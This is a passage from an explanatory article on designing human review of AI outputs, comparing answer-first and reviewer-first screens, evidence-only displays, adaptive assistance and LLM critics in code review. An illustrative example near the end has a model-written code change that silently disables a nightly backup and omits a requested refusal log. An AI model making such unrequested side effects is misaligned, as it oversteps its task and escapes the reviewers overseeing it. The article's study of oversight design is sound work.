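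Accuracy must therefore have fallen when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people found the carbohydrate source about 72% of the time with answer-first and about 67% with the forcing designs.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, gave 150 Spanish participants three criminal cases, each with witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the last. The answer-first group confirmed or modified the AI's rating and then gave their own judgment. The reviewer-first group did these steps in reverse order.

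In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of the reviewer-first group were correct when they judged before seeing its rating, compared with 36.8% of the answer-first group, who judged after seeing it. This shows how much harm a wrong answer can do, because only the answer-first group had seen it, but it does not show that reviewer-first leads to better final decisions. When the reviewer-first group went on to confirm or modify the AI's rating, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, which was not significantly different from the answer-first group's 34.2% at that step.

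Few people accepted the wrong rating (10 of 74 in the reviewer-first group and 15 of 76 in the answer-first group). By subtraction, 32 and 35 people must have chosen "medium", the only other option. So the AI's mistake mostly led people to compromise, which a simple count of over-reliance would not include.

A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, gave much the same result. People again judged more accurately before they had seen a wrong rating, but this advantage was gone by the final decision, when they confirmed or modified the AI's ratings. At that step, 31.3% of the reviewer-first group and 29.5% of the answer-first group got all three misleading cases right.

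### When reviewer-first improves accuracy

Reviewer-first tends to help when the model is wrong and hurt when it is right. Fogliato and colleagues report accuracy in both cases for the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least, where the answer key is most reliable. Accuracy was 62% with answer-first and 66% with reviewer-first when the model was wrong, and 96% with answer-first and 94% with reviewer-first when it was right.

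Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. Let a be the model's accuracy. Suppose that switching from answer-first to reviewer-first raises the reviewers' accuracy by g when the model is wrong and lowers it by l when the model is right. The overall change in accuracy is then:

(1 − a)g − a·l

Reviewer-first therefore raises accuracy only if (1 − a)g is greater than a·l. Rearranged, the condition is:

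a < g / (g + l)

With Fogliato and colleagues' figures, g is 4 points and l is 2 points, so the break-even point is 4/6, or two thirds. Reviewer-first would raise accuracy if the model were right less often than that, and lower it if the model were right more often.

The radiologists' model was right 94% of the time. In 10,000 findings, it would be right about 9,400 times and wrong about 600 times. Switching from answer-first to reviewer-first would lose 188 correct decisions (2% of the 9,400) and prevent 24 accepted AI errors (4% of the 600). The switch would be worthwhile only if accepting an AI error were at least about eight times as harmful as losing a correct answer.

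An eight-to-one ratio is hard to justify because accepted AI errors and lost correct answers can each result in a missed finding or a false alarm. A missed fracture harms the dog equally whether the model or the radiologist missed it first. To justify the ratio, the model's errors would have to be unusually dangerous or unusually hard to catch later.

The calculation is only an illustration, because the differences are well within the study's uncertainty. The standard error is about 4.5 points for the 4-point gain and about 1.4 points for the 2-point loss. The data are consistent with a true gain of 8 points and a true loss of 1 point, which would make the ratio about two to one, but also with a gain of 2 points and a loss of 3, which would make it more than twenty to one.

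The 94% is also the model's accuracy over all 33 findings, while the gain and loss come only from those with low expected disagreement. It makes the model sound better than it was, because only about 7% of the findings were present, so a model that never flagged anything would have been right 93% of the time. When this model flagged a finding, the answer key agreed only 52% of the time. The sensible order may therefore differ for flagged and unflagged findings, but the researchers don't report the gain and loss separately for each.

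The table below shows accuracy with answer-first, then with reviewer-first. The figures from Buçinca and colleagues combine reviewer-first with the other two forcing designs, and the ones marked "about" are calculated from their averages.

| | Model wrong | Model right | Break-even model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues, low-disagreement findings | 62% → 66% | 96% → 94% | 67% |
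| Buçinca and colleagues, finding the carbohydrate source | 8% → 27% | about 72% → 67% | about 79% |
| Buçinca and colleagues, whole task including the replacement | 3% → 9% | about 46% → 41% | about 56% |
| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment, AI-assisted step | 34% → 43% | not reported | cannot be calculated |

The two rows from the meal experiment cover the same people and the same questions, but one break-even point is above the AI's actual accuracy of 75% and the other is below it. Forcing people to think first slightly improved their choice of what to remove and slightly worsened the complete answer, but neither overall difference was significant.

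The rule also assumes that the gain g and loss l stay the same as the model improves, but they may change. Reviewers have a reason to stay alert when every fourth answer is wrong, but they may stop looking for errors when they see only one a week. Values of g and l from an experiment with frequent errors may therefore not apply to a model that rarely makes any.

### Keeping or abandoning a recorded judgment

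The radiologists' reluctance to revise probably made them somewhat less accurate, at least as measured against the majority-vote answer key. They disagreed with the model on about 11% of findings, and the model was about 4 points more accurate overall, so it must have been right in roughly seven out of ten disagreements.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest several reasons why people hold on to a recorded judgment. Going back to a finished case takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption. People also tend to look for evidence that supports their decision. In earlier research cited in the paper, people who reversed a decision regretted it more, even when the reversal improved the outcome. The radiologists may also have kept their judgments because they had just examined the image, the model's output added no new facts about the dog, and about half of its flags were wrong.

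Even so, participants in Agudo and colleagues' experiments abandoned good judgments. They were laypeople with little reason to feel sure of themselves, which must explain part of the difference between them and the radiologists. The screens also worked differently. The radiologists returned to a form that contained their own answers, which stood unless they changed them. Agudo and colleagues' participants had to confirm or modify the AI's rating, so the easiest action was to accept it. Nobody has shown that this caused the difference, but a designer who wants provisional judgments to survive should probably keep them on the screen as the default.

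A reviewer can also get around a reviewer-first screen by entering anything in the form just to reveal the model's answer. This would be easy on the radiologists' screen, where every answer was preset to "no" and 0%, so a reviewer could submit the form without changing anything. About three quarters of the likelihood estimates stayed at 0%, and Fogliato and colleagues could not tell which were real judgments and which were untouched sliders.

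However, the radiologists do not seem to have left the form blank and then copied the model's flags. The model flagged about 11% of findings, or roughly 145 per person, so anyone who did this would have made more revisions than all eight participants made together. But these were volunteers in a short study run by their employer. A radiologist with 60 cases left at the end of a shift has a stronger reason to skip the form.

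Starting with blank fields would make careless entries easier to spot, because the reviewer would have to choose every answer. On this form, it would also add at least 33 clicks per X-ray, nearly all of them to mark a finding as absent.

### Time and what reviewers think of it

Reviewer-first did not measurably slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the fastest radiologist averaged just over a minute and the slowest more than six, so the study could easily have missed an extra half minute per case. Answer-first radiologists may also have spent time checking the model's flags, and several participants complained about searching for findings that weren't there.

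The reviewer-first group nonetheless felt that the model slowed them down. Asked whether it had made them faster, they gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the answer-first group. They also called the model useful on fewer images (17% against 36%) and seemed less willing to use it in their daily work (3.2 against 4.2), but neither difference was statistically significant. Their ratings are understandable, since the model's answer arrived after they had done the work and almost never changed the result.

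Participants in the meal experiment also rated the forcing designs as more complex than the answer-first ones. Across all designs, the people who liked and trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong. A company that chooses the interface its users prefer could therefore choose the one with which they miss the most errors.

The forcing designs helped some participants more than others. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. The designs raised fully correct answers on misleading questions from 2% to 11% among high scorers, while the rise from 3% to 6% among low scorers was not statistically significant. The high scorers were also the group that liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones.

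### Too few wrong answers

The gain from reviewer-first comes entirely from cases where the model is wrong, and most experiments contain few of them. Each participant in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment saw one wrong answer, and each participant in the meal experiment saw three with each design. The model used in the radiology experiment was wrong on about 80 of the 1,320 findings, and on fewer once the researchers excluded findings that radiologists tend to dispute.

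To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 62% to 66%, an experiment needs about 2,250 decisions about wrong answers on each screen. If the model is right 94% of the time, reaching that number takes about 37,500 decisions per screen. The requirement is even higher in practice because decisions by the same person, or about the same image, tend to be similar. A study with eight radiologists on one of its screens could not collect nearly enough decisions.

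Researchers can make the AI wrong more often, as Buçinca and colleagues (25%) and Agudo and colleagues (33%) did, or pick cases that the model finds difficult. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analyzes 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, 76 of which the model got wrong. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the rise was 5.3 points and not significant. The paper treats this difference as evidence of over-reliance, but the evidence is weak because people who saw the answers did no worse than people without help on the questions the model got wrong.

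That analysis did not compare the two orders, but the model was right on only 38% of those questions, which is below every break-even point in the table above. If the older results carry over, reviewer-first would suit such questions even if it does not suit the others. This is one argument for deciding case by case when to show the answer.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines the opposite situation, where the model is usually better than the person. People checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The AI assistant did better than unassisted people on every requirement. People who used it caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones. The study compared assisted with unassisted reviewers, so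 it doesn't show which order would have been better. It does suggest that a design which makes people ignore a good assistant could make their reviews less accurate.

The online shopping experiment in *First Impressions* varied where the AI summary appeared, but its results can't give a value for g or l because a shopper's opinion of a product has no correct answer.

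## Showing part of the answer, or showing it only in some cases

The experiments so far compared ways of showing the model's whole answer in every case. Showing only part of it, or showing it only in some cases, might keep most of the benefit of a good model while limiting the damage from its mistakes.

### Giving people only the doubtful cases

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested several of these designs at Google DeepMind. The task was to fact-check 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict served as the answer key.

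A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now several generations old, checked the sentences. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence, threw out the badly formatted results (leaving about 33 on average) and took the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. If 20 of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 61%.

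The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The human raters were members of the public whom the researchers had recruited online and had not selected for skill at fact-checking. They were right 75.1% of the time individually, and 80.6% of the time when the researchers took a majority vote on each sentence. (The paper's appendix puts the majority vote at 84.7%, which is still below the model.)

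However, people did better than the model where it was least sure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human verdicts for those sentences and the model's verdicts for the rest. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, and 91.3% when people could see evidence that the model had found.

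Turning the percentages into numbers of correct sentences shows where the gains came from:

| | Sentences | Model alone | People on doubtful sentences | People with evidence on doubtful sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model confident | 1,638 | 1,513 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| Model doubtful | 280 | 169 | 200 | 237 |
| Total | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) | 1,750 (91.2%) |

The last total comes to 91.2% instead of 91.3% because the published percentages are rounded. The same result follows from a simple formula:

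gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy − model's accuracy on those cases)

People received 14.6% of the sentences and beat the model on them by 10.8 points, so the overall gain was about 1.6 points. The gain can't be large when the model handles 85% of the cases. It also depends on the confidence score, because a score that is equally high for right and wrong answers can't help identify which cases to send to people.

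The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they measured accuracy on, which probably inflates the result a little. A range of other cut-offs below 74% also beat the model alone, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

### Evidence without a verdict

People were already better than the model on the doubtful sentences, so seeing its output could easily have made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues tested this in ten experiments, each with about 72 people. One group worked alone, and the other nine saw different parts of the model's output. The table covers the 280 doubtful sentences. It gives the accuracy of individual raters, so the unassisted figure is below the 71.3% from the majority vote. "No clear change" means no statistically significant difference from the unassisted group.

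| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3%, better | 79.3%, better | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Quotations and reasoning | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and confidence | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
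| Verdict | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8%, no clear change | 86%, better | About 45%, worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84%, better | Worse |
| Two opposing arguments ("debate") | 64.9%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

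Showing raters the verdict and reasoning together helped them most when the model was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, seeing both lowered raters' accuracy from about 60% to 45%. The 45% is not in the paper but follows from the other figures.

The evidence-only display was the only one that helped when the model was right, did no detectable harm when it was wrong, and raised accuracy overall. One likely reason is that the quotations came word for word from web pages. Even when the model draws the wrong conclusion from the right page, a rater who sees only the page may draw the right one.

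The evidence still isn't neutral, because the model chose which passages to quote, and they came from a run that had reached its final verdict. If it quotes three pages that support a claim and none that contradict it, a rater can easily guess what it concluded. The display probably works best when the model looks for evidence on both sides, as Jain and colleagues trained theirs to do.

The statistical evidence for this display is also weaker than the table suggests. Its advantage over no help had a p-value of 0.023. With nine displays tested, at least one result this strong would turn up by chance nearly one time in five even if none of them worked, assuming independent tests. The evidence-only group did significantly better than the debate group and the group that saw a verdict with a confidence score, but not significantly better than the others.

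Whether to hide the verdict also depends on how often the model is right in the cases under review. Showing only the evidence, rather than the quotations, reasoning and verdict, gained about 19 points when the model was wrong and lost about 7 when it was right. Evidence-only is better, by the break-even rule from the previous section, when the model is right less than about 74% of the time. It was right on only 60.5% of the doubtful sentences. On sentences where the model was more confident, Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller displays did better than evidence alone, but the model alone did better still.

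### Confidence scores, effort and debate

Raters who saw these low-confidence verdicts with a confidence score did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the model was wrong, even though the screen gave a percentage and labelled the confidence "low". Jain and colleagues found no significant harm from showing a verdict alone, but this difference may only reflect the significance threshold. At least one of the displays without significant harm had an estimated effect almost as large as that of the verdict with confidence.

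The experiments also suggest that laziness isn't the main reason people follow wrong answers. Every form of assistance made raters slower, and search results alone took longest, whereas a verdict that mainly saved effort should have made them faster. In a follow-up, the researchers offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right. Those who saw the reasoning and verdict still did worse than unassisted raters when the model was wrong. However, people may spend plenty of time reading an argument without questioning it.

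In the debate condition, raters saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This removed both the over-reliance and the benefit that came from showing a single output. It may not have been a good test of debate, because the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides, neither side could reply to the other, and raters had twice as much text to read as in the next longest display. Many raters may have ignored the text.

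### When practice removes the benefit

Some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% was probably due to practice. The 89.3% came from raters in the first round of the study. The 91.3% came from a later round open to all previous participants, so many of the raters who saw the evidence had practised.

A final round allowed a fairer comparison. By then, unassisted raters from the same pool were individually right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The combination of people and model was right 90.3% of the time when unassisted people handled the doubtful sentences, and 90.5% when the people handling them had the evidence. The evidence now added 0.2 points, which was not a significant gain, compared with 2 points earlier.

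Seeing the full display, including the verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy. On the doubtful sentences, individual accuracy was 70.0% with the full display and 74.1% without help. Combined accuracy fell to 88.9%, still above the model's 87.7%.

Perhaps people who have learned to search well gain little from someone else's searches but can still be persuaded by a wrong argument. The weaker raters may also have dropped out, so that the pool improved more than the individuals did. In either case, if an organisation tests a display on new reviewers and then keeps it for years, the display may stop helping its reviewers.

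### Advice on request

The fact-checking study varied what people saw, while *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) varied when they saw it. Members of the public living in Germany looked at pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same man, much as a border officer compares a traveller with a passport photo. A real face-recognition model was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that the model could be wrong but not how often.

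In the first of three experiments, 80 people judged 160 pairs each. For half of the pairs, the model's verdict ("match" or "mismatch") was visible from the start. For the other half, they could press a key to see it, which they did only 26.5% of the time.

Overall accuracy was about the same with both designs. When the model was right, people did slightly better if its verdict was always visible, because those who didn't ask for it missed good advice. When the model was wrong, people who hadn't asked did better than people who had seen the verdict, whether by request or by default. Those who hadn't asked had presumably skipped the advice on pairs they felt sure about, so some of their success may reflect easier decisions.

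People who asked for the model's verdict were more likely to follow it than people who saw it automatically. Kokje and colleagues suggest that they asked because they were undecided. If so, a request button protects reviewers from bad advice mainly where they need little help. The earlier meal experiment can't show whether such a button reduces over-reliance, because its results for three designs are combined.

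The second experiment tested letting people request more detail. Its 77 participants always saw the model's verdict. For half of the pairs they also saw a similarity score, where anything above 60% counted as a match. For the other half they had to ask for the score, which they did in 12.6% of cases. This time, people who asked were less likely to agree with the model, perhaps because they only asked when they already doubted it. That made them less accurate when the model was right. They were more accurate on average when it was wrong, but not significantly.

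A request for the score was a weak sign that the model was wrong. People asked for it on 19.9% of the pairs the model got wrong and 12.0% of those it got right. The model was wrong on 7.5% of all pairs, so it must have been wrong on about 12% of the pairs where someone asked. An organisation could use such requests to help choose cases for a second reviewer, although the model would be right in most of those cases.

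### Advice only on disagreement

In the last experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 86 people each judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with the model's verdict always visible, and 40 with the verdict shown only after a disagreement. In the disagreement-only design, participants first recorded a provisional judgment. If it differed from the model's, they saw the model's verdict and made a final decision; otherwise they moved on to the next pair.

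The paper reports the results as percentages. Converted into numbers of decisions, the results for the disagreement-only design were:

| | Model right (3,182 decisions) | Model wrong (258 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model, so saw no advice | 2,844 correct | 66 incorrect |
| Disagreed, then switched to its answer | 200 correct | 31 incorrect |
| Disagreed and kept their own answer | 138 incorrect | 161 correct |

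In total, people got 3,205 of 3,440 decisions right, or 93.2%. That is slightly better than the model's 92.5% and not significantly different from the 92.3% when the verdict was always visible. People did better with either design than without advice. Their lead over the model is only 23 decisions and comes from the 530 disagreements, where they got 361 right and always switching to the model's answer would have got 338 right.

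In the 66 decisions in the top right cell, the reviewer and the model made the same mistake. The design misses these errors because only a disagreement prompts a second look. They made up two thirds of the errors that occurred when the model was wrong.

Shared mistakes were common because people and the model tended to get the same pairs wrong. The provisional judgments were wrong 10.6% of the time when the model was right, but 25.6% of the time when it was wrong. If people had been no worse on the pairs the model got wrong, there would have been about 27 shared mistakes instead of 66. Anyone who assumed that people and models err independently would badly underestimate the risk of shared mistakes.

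### Did it reduce over-reliance?

According to the abstract, designs that delay advice can reduce over-reliance "but at the cost of underreliance on correct advice". The detailed results for the disagreement-only design seem to contradict this. Under-reliance was 4.01% of all decisions, down from 5.58% when the verdict was always visible, and over-reliance was 0.9%, down from 2.12%.

The apparent contradiction comes from using different denominators. People in the disagreement-only design rejected correct advice 41% of the times they saw it (138 of 338), compared with about 6% when the verdict was always visible. In this sense they were more sceptical. But the always-visible condition includes thousands of easy pairs on which almost everyone would have agreed with the model anyway, while the disagreement-only design showed advice only to people who had already chosen the other answer. As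 a share of all decisions, rejections of a correct model were less common in the disagreement-only design.

The fall in over-reliance from 2.12% to 0.9% compares two different measures. The 2.12% includes everyone who agreed with a wrong verdict on the screen, even those who would have made the same mistake alone. The 0.9% includes only people who switched to the model's wrong answer, not the 66 who agreed with it from the start. If we count every decision that matched a wrong model answer, the disagreement-only design did worse, at 2.82% compared with 2.12%.

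The disagreement-only design produced fewer errors when the model was right and more when it was wrong. Reviewer-first designs usually do the opposite. Both differences were statistically significant, but each design had only 258 decisions in which the model was wrong, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Professional face-checkers might also behave differently.

People who correctly rejected the model's advice were more confident than people who correctly accepted it. A reviewer who changes her mind for a good reason may therefore still feel unsure, and an organisation shouldn't take her low confidence as a sign that she was wrong to switch.

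### Adaptive display

The designs above apply the same rule to every reviewer, while an adaptive display chooses what to show based on the case and the reviewer. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) describe this choice as a dilemma about when and how often to offer assistance.

One solution is to try different displays on many people and learn which works best in which situation. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) did this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, using a task in which people chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. For someone who wants to become more flexible, for example, pilates and yoga are better than running and rope skipping. The simulated AI recommended the worse set in 25% of cases during training and 28.6% in the final tests.

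The system could show nothing, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. It chose among these using five facts:

- whether the person's need for cognition (enjoyment of mental effort) is high or low
- whether the case turned on the exercise goal, intensity, safety or a medical condition
- how well she had done so far on cases of that type
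- how well she had done on three opening questions
- whether the AI's recommendation was right

The second of these has four possible values and the others have two each, which makes 64 possible situations.

To collect training data, the researchers gave 142 people largely random displays for 24 decisions each. They then used Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which action to take. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how well display a works in situation s, and updates it after each decision:

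Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, α controls how far one result moves the estimate, and γ is the weight given to later rewards. The "max" term is the estimated value of the best display a′ in the next situation, s′.

When the goal was accuracy, the reward was 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an incorrect one, and the researchers set γ to zero. The update then becomes:

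Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r − Q(s, a)]

The reinforcement learning here is simple. The system estimates how often people were right after each display in each situation, then picks the display with the highest estimate. The researchers also trained a version to improve people's skills. It rewarded correct answers on later questions that people answered without help, and weighted future rewards almost as heavily as immediate ones.

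There were 3,408 training decisions for 256 combinations of situation and display, an average of about 13 per combination. Where the AI was wrong, the average was about seven. With so little data, some of the system's choices must have been due to chance.

Even so, in two experiments with 316 and 964 participants, people who used the accuracy version made significantly more correct decisions than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. They also did better than people who saw only explanations, random displays, or the displays that aimed to improve their skills. According to Harvard's engineering school, people and the AI together often did better than either alone.

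The version designed to improve skills was less successful. It led to more learning than the accuracy version only among people with low need for cognition, and only in the first experiment.

The accuracy result needs a large qualification, because the system had access to whether each recommendation was right. Harvard SEAS describes it as taking account of how confident the AI is, but Buçinca and colleagues used the correct answers in place of a confidence score and acknowledge that this is unrealistic. If a system showed all the right recommendations and hid all the wrong ones, someone who knew nothing about exercise could accept every recommendation shown, guess on the rest, and answer about 86% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% for the AI. The actual system did not follow such a simple rule, but it could use the same information.

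A real system would have to rely on something like the confidence score in the fact-checking study. Even when that score was low, the model was right on 60.5% of sentences, so a display that hid every low-confidence verdict would hide more correct verdicts than incorrect ones.

In the training data, people with low need for cognition rarely pressed the button to request advice, while those with high need for cognition were more than twice as likely to press it. For many people, then, offering advice only on request may be almost the same as offering none.

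*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, by Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, presents Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about the individual decision-maker and learns which form of support suits her as she works. This avoids assuming that she resembles earlier participants, but the tool has to try some unhelpful displays on her to find out what works. That may be acceptable for exercise plans but not for cancer diagnoses. Buçinca and colleagues instead learned from existing data, which lets designers inspect the system's choices before anyone relies on them.

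### What reviewers can infer from missing advice

When a design shows advice only in some cases, reviewers can learn something from whether it appears. Participants in the disagreement-only experiment knew the rule, so they could infer that the model agreed with them whenever no advice appeared. Since there were only two possible answers, they could work out the model's answer in every case once they had committed to a provisional judgment. Those judgments were right 88% of the time overall, 98% of the time when no advice followed and 36% of the time when it did. The design gave participants no chance to reconsider when they and the model agreed.

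A reviewer who receives only doubtful cases should give the model's answers less weight, because the model is less reliable on those cases than its overall record suggests. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that a sentence is accurate, but the model classifies it as inaccurate. If she assumes that the model is right 87.7% of the time, as it is over all sentences, she should lower her estimate to about 25%. But if she knows that it is right only 60.5% of the time on the sentences she receives, she should lower her estimate only to about 60% and keep her original answer. These estimates assume that the model is equally reliable on accurate and inaccurate sentences, and that its mistakes are independent of hers. A designer who sends her only doubtful cases and shows her the model's answers should therefore tell her how reliable the model is on those cases.

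Adaptive displays are harder to interpret. If a system tends to show recommendations when they are right, people may learn to accept whatever appears. That habit would have been reasonable in the exercise experiments, where the system had access to the correct answers, but it would be dangerous with a system that relies on imperfect confidence scores. An exploratory analysis in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that people form such habits. It suggests that the strategies people learn for using assistance depend on the kind of assistance they have seen before.

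A recommendation may be missing because the model's confidence is low, because the system predicts that the reviewer will do well without help, or because it is set to give her practice. She can't tell which applies unless the screen gives the reason. She might want to ask a colleague about a case where the model's confidence is low, but she can get on with a case that was left to her because it is easy.

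## When the model's output is itself the thing under review

The designer can still choose what the reviewer does before seeing the work and what she sees afterward. Before the work appears, she can read the original request and write down what a good result must do, or outline how she would do the job herself. She then reads the work and records her comments before the screen shows any other assessment of it, such as another model's critique, a statement of confidence, or other reviewers' verdicts. She doesn't need these to judge the work, and they can anchor her just as a model answer can.

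### One code change on two screens

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what the order might change. A user asks for a Python function that opens only files inside the folder "/safedir". The model's function checks whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". This looks right, but files in a folder called "/safedir_private" also pass the check, because their paths start with the same characters.

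Suppose the user also wanted a log of every refusal, but the model left it out. The model also changed a setting in a second file, which stops the nightly backup. A critique by another model flags the path check but neither of the other problems.

One possible screen shows the reviewer the code, the critique beside the relevant line, and a colleague's approval all at once. She checks the flagged line, agrees with the critique and asks for a fix. The missing log is easy to overlook because there is no line of code to attach a comment to.

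On a staged screen, she first sees only the request. She writes that the function must refuse everything outside the folder, log refusals, and affect nothing else. Then she reads the code and records her comments before she sees the critique and her colleague's verdict. The table shows what she would probably catch with each screen, based on how people behaved in the earlier experiments.

| Problem | Everything at once | Criteria, then code, then critique |
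|---|---|---|
| Path check accepts similar folder names | Probably caught, because the critique flags it | Caught if she knows this trick, or when the critique appears |
| No log of refusals | Easily missed | Probably caught, because she wrote it down |
| Backup setting changed in a second file | Easily missed | More likely caught, because she is looking for side effects |
| The request names the wrong folder | Missed | Missed |

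The staged screen reliably helps her catch the path problem only if she is willing to add to a review she thought she had finished, and the veterinary radiologists rarely revised theirs. Neither screen helps with the last problem because both are designed on the assumption that the request is correct.

Real changes are often harder to review than this one. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) notes that model-written changes typically span more files than human ones and are presented with the same confidence throughout, so reviewers can't tell which parts to check most carefully.

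Written criteria could also help the critic. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on Python functions with one planted bug each. Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule. When recognising a bug required knowledge of the field's rules and the AI reviewers had no specification, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. For one function that used the wrong method to interpolate a rate, all five reviews criticised something else and declared the code correct. Each experiment used only five functions, so the percentages are weak evidence about code in general.

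### Whether critiques narrow the search

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested something close to the everything-at-once screen. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and gave them to 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. The developers did 24 reviews without help, 24 with a GPT-4 review already in the editor, and 24 starting from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote these complete reviews themselves but told the developers that a machine had written them.

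| | No help | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| All problems reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Minutes per review (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Minutes per review (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Different lines commented on, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's review made the developers' reports longer without helping them find more of the planted problems. The extra problems it raised were mostly minor. Two other developers rated their severity at 1.6 on average on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.2 for the planted problems. The machine reviews did not save time either, even when they were complete, because developers still had to read and check them. The differences in time were not statistically significant. Tufano and colleagues did not count false alarms, but developers kept an average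 of 7.1 of the 8.8 problems that GPT-4 raised, so they rejected about a fifth.

Tufano and colleagues conclude that developers concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had flagged and searched little elsewhere. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers ended up with 50%. If the developers had also found half of the planted problems on their own, and whether they found a problem was unrelated to whether GPT-4 had found it, they would have ended up with about 71%.

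This is suggestive, but GPT-4 may have mostly found the easy problems. The developers would then have found the same ones without it, and its review would have added nothing however widely they searched. The smaller number of lines is also ambiguous, because developers who start with the same comments and keep most of them will comment on many of the same lines even if they read everything else carefully. The study was also small, and its results are consistent with GPT-4's review either halving or doubling a developer's odds of finding a planted problem.

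Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the machine's review only after the developer has finished her own. That is sensible, but none of the developers in their study worked in that order.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI got better results from a critique shown from the start. They trained a model called CriticGPT to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who took about 50 minutes to review a piece of code without help. In the assisted condition, CriticGPT's comments were already in the form, and contractors could delete or edit them or add their own. They often deleted comments and less often added them.

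Contractors using CriticGPT were less likely to leave out a serious problem than contractors working without it, and they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. They raised more false alarms (invented bugs and trivial complaints) than unaided contractors, but fewer than CriticGPT alone.

The two studies' results probably differ because the critics differed in quality. CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did, so a contractor who added nothing to its critique would still hand in a better review than she could have written alone. GPT-4 found fewer of the planted problems than Tufano and colleagues' developers typically found unaided. CriticGPT may still have narrowed the contractors' search. No contractor saw its critique after first reviewing the code on their own, so we can't tell what they would have added.

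CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a fault in one of these answers, a person who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than "flawless". When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, this happened in 6% of cases. Part of the gap arises because CriticGPT picked out the suspicious answers, and weak criticisms may also have persuaded some people.

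These models are now old, but false alarms remained a problem in later work. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) found that models made incorrect suggestions for up to 24.8% of correct code blocks. At that rate, if 90 of 100 blocks were correct, a reviewer would get about 22 bad suggestions on them, more than twice the number of faulty blocks.

There is also no clear evidence from companies that automated reviews save work. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found that the number of comments people wrote stayed about the same and that changes took longer to close, perhaps because programmers were fixing more of the problems. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) tested two tools at a company, one that led the review and one that developers could question as they worked. This comparison is close to the choice between showing a critique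 early and showing it on request, but the study examined how developers used and perceived the tools, not how many errors they caught.

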